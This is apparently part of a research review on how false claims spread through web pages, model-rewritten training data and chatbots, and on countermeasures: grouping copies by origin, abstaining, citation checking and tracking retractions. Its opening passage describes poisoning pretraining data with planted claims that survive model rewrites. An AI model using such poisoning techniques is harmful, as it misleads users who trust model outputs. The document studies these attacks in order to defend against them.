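Some developers use language models to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose for training. This could turn one false page into several differently worded ones, but the available evidence covers only how much planted content survives in model-written text, not whether it multiplies. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that about two thirds of planted claims survived a single rewrite. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) examined new text written by models that had already trained on planted content. Less than 0.1 percent of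 that text contained the planted content, because the prompts used to generate it rarely touched on the subject.

Neither result covers a corpus that includes several rewrites of each page. If developers rewrote a false page five times and two thirds of the rewrites kept its claim, the corpus would gain about three more statements of that claim. If they rewrote every page equally often, more documents would contain the claim, but its share of the corpus would hardly change. The effect would then depend on whether the number of documents or their share matters more for learning, which the experiments with planted text have not settled.

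### Grouping pages by origin

To address copying, software can group pages that it judges to share an origin, then give the model one entry per group before it answers. One rule for grouping, from *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), is to trace each source to its "evidence root", or origin, instead of counting outlets.

Metales and colleagues tested grouping on real news articles into which they had inserted true and false claims. Their software compared wording and also checked whether a later article added new names, numbers or quotations. The model then judged each claim from either all the reports or only the earliest report in each group. The table gives the percentage of claims the model accepted.

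| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57 | 9 | 56 | 7 |
| False, reworded | 67 | 14 | 62 | 9 |
| False, reworded with invented details | 67 | 34 | 62 | 25 |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62 | 61 | 30 | 30 |
| True | 51 | 49 | 34 | 24 |

The result for reprints is partly circular, because the researchers had used the same software to find those reprints. The results for reworded articles don't have this problem. Grouping did not help with two sources that had agreed to tell the same lie, since neither had copied the other. It also reduced Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims by ten points, because repetition had been raising its acceptance of those as well.

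Newer models gained less in a simulation that grouped reports by wording alone. The share of copied false claims they accepted fell from 63 to 47 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 75 to 65 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash tends to accept a claim from a single report, so removing the other nine or ten can't help much.

Small error rates in grouping copies also add up. If the software recognizes 92 percent of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57 percent, and a missed copy looks like a second source. Grouping separate sources together by mistake weakens well-supported claims. When Liu, Zhou and Wang merged text from four separate sources into one record without changing the words, the probability of the answer the text supported fell by 9 to 32 percentage points.

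### Searching further, showing the count and abstaining

A chatbot that finds only one origin for a claim could search again before answering. GPT-5 hardly did so in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, so developers would probably have to build in a rule, such as one that makes the chatbot keep searching until it finds a second origin or reaches a limit. Searching again takes time, and in a data void it may only turn up more copies.

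The chatbot could also tell the user what it found, for example "eight pages, all based on one press release". Metales and colleagues gave models similar information in a table that listed the outlet and original source of each report. With three copies of a false claim, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 76 to 1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100 to 49 percent, while phi4's stayed near 90 percent. People may react differently from these models. The chatbot could also group the pages incorrectly, and a mistaken "three independent sources" would make a false claim more convincing.

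Abstaining works much better if the model can identify which reports are copies. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 89 percent of false claims about invented people after one report, 41 percent after three copies, and none after three differently worded reports. With a note that the reports all came from one story, it answered "unsure" every time. Grading that gives credit for "I don't know" may encourage a model to abstain, but the model still has to identify when three pages come from one source. A model that abstains when it has only one source will also decline to confirm many true claims.

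### Checking citations

An automated checker compares a citing sentence with the passage it cites. *How Are Citations Wrong?* tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations. Their F1 scores for judging whether a citation was correct, averaged over correct and incorrect citations, ranged from about 90 to 97 percent.

Citations in real papers would be harder to check because the test supplied the relevant passage, whereas a working checker has to find it. People had also created most of the errors by altering correct citations, and in 45 percent of the incorrect citations the passage didn't support the claim at all, which the models detected easily. They were much worse at classifying subtler errors, such as overgeneralizing a specific finding, though a model that misclassified an error may still have detected that the citation was wrong. A bigger concern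 is that the models tended to correct odd phrases in their reasoning before judging them, so a checker that did this might approve "vegetative electron microscopy".

Even an accurate checker would flag many correct quotations. Suppose it catches 95 percent of wrong quotations and flags 5 percent of correct ones. About 170 of every 1,000 quotations would be wrong at the error rate Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. The checker would catch about 162 of these and flag about 42 correct ones, so about one flag in five would be mistaken. An editor would still have only about 204 quotations to check by hand instead of 1,000.

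Simpler tools check only whether a cited work exists and whether the citation has the right details. *CiteCheck* (2026) looks up each reference in outside scholarly sources, and *CiteAudit* (2026) provides a benchmark for such tools. These tools should catch most invented papers, but the letter about opioid addiction would pass because it exists.

Authors can prevent many errors by reading and citing the paper with the original data instead of a review. Citing the original without reading it would leave the error in place. In Simkin and Roychowdhury's copying model, if 50 percent of authors consulted the original instead of 22 percent, the eventual share of wrong citations would fall from 4.6 to about 2 percent. Those figures are for misprints, and the effect on claims could be larger or smaller.

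### Retractions and accurate pages

Researchers keep citing papers after journals retract them. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found 6,327 such citations. Of the 792 retracted articles with any citations, 78 percent were cited at least once after retraction, and 30 percent were cited more often after retraction than before. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, 47 percent of 5,693 citations came at least a year after retraction.

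Retraction may still reduce citations. *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* found that the median article had four citations before retraction and one afterward, excluding the first year. But this comparison is weak evidence, because the two periods can differ in length and interest in most papers fades anyway. Comparing retracted papers with similar unretracted papers would be a better test. Some later citations may also be warnings about the paper.

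The ophthalmology study found no significant difference between articles with "retraction" in the title and those without, so clearer marking may not be enough. Authors who copy a reference from an old list may never see the new title. Others find no notice because the database they search lacks it. *A systematic review of ENT retractions*, which covers ear, nose and throat medicine, found seven retraction notices missing from PubMed. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* also lists late notices and poor indexing among the reasons that retracted papers are still cited. Software that checks every reference against a list of retractions would not rely on the author having seen a notice.

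Developers could use the same list to remove retracted papers from a corpus. Adding a notice to each paper would probably do less, because warnings helped little when Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents.

If a chatbot searches the web, publishing an accurate page where none exists may help more than any filter. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's test, o3 mostly stopped using figures from fan fiction once Britannica gave different ones. A page on an unfamiliar site could have much less effect, especially if a false page ranks above it. Someone also has to notice the falsehood before writing the page.

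### True claims with only one source

Any method that discounts rarely stated claims will also suppress some true ones. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported finding a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of nearly all their patients with ulcers. Most doctors at the time blamed ulcers on stress and stomach acid. Marshall and Warren were right about the bacterium's role, but a system that counted documents would have favored the textbook explanation. It would also have discounted the neglected papers on beta amyloid. Checking answers against a database of established medical knowledge, as Alber and colleagues did, has the same weakness.

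In their simulation, Metales and colleagues measured how many true claims were lost under a rule that accepted a claim only if it appeared to have two separate origins. The rule accepted 80 percent of true claims when 20 percent of them had a single source, and 22 percent when 80 percent had a single source. It also accepted more than 40 percent of copied false claims, because the software sometimes mistook a copy for a second origin. In the same simulation, giving phi4 one report per group, without requiring a second origin, reduced the share of true claims accepted by less than three percentage points.

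Removing the extra weight of copies harms minority findings much less than demanding several sources does, because a single-source claim can keep whatever weight its source deserves. To judge that weight, a method would need to account for the evidence the source gives. Marshall and Warren described biopsies from 100 patients, which other doctors could repeat, while Germain's page about hot dogs gave only a ranking.

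The method would also need to account for which other sources should exist by now if the claim were true. Suppose a single source raises the odds of a claim to 4 to 1. If a real public contest would have a 90 percent chance of leaving another trace online, finding none cuts the odds to a tenth of that, or 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29 percent. For a laboratory result published last week, nobody would expect a second source yet, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Once other laboratories have had time to repeat the work, a lack of reports from them is also evidence, but its strength depends on whether journals would have published a failure.

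Until someone confirms the claim, a chatbot can report it as the unconfirmed finding of one study. Metales and colleagues likewise recommend that a model that keeps learning from the news be able to answer "not enough independent evidence yet" and wait for more.
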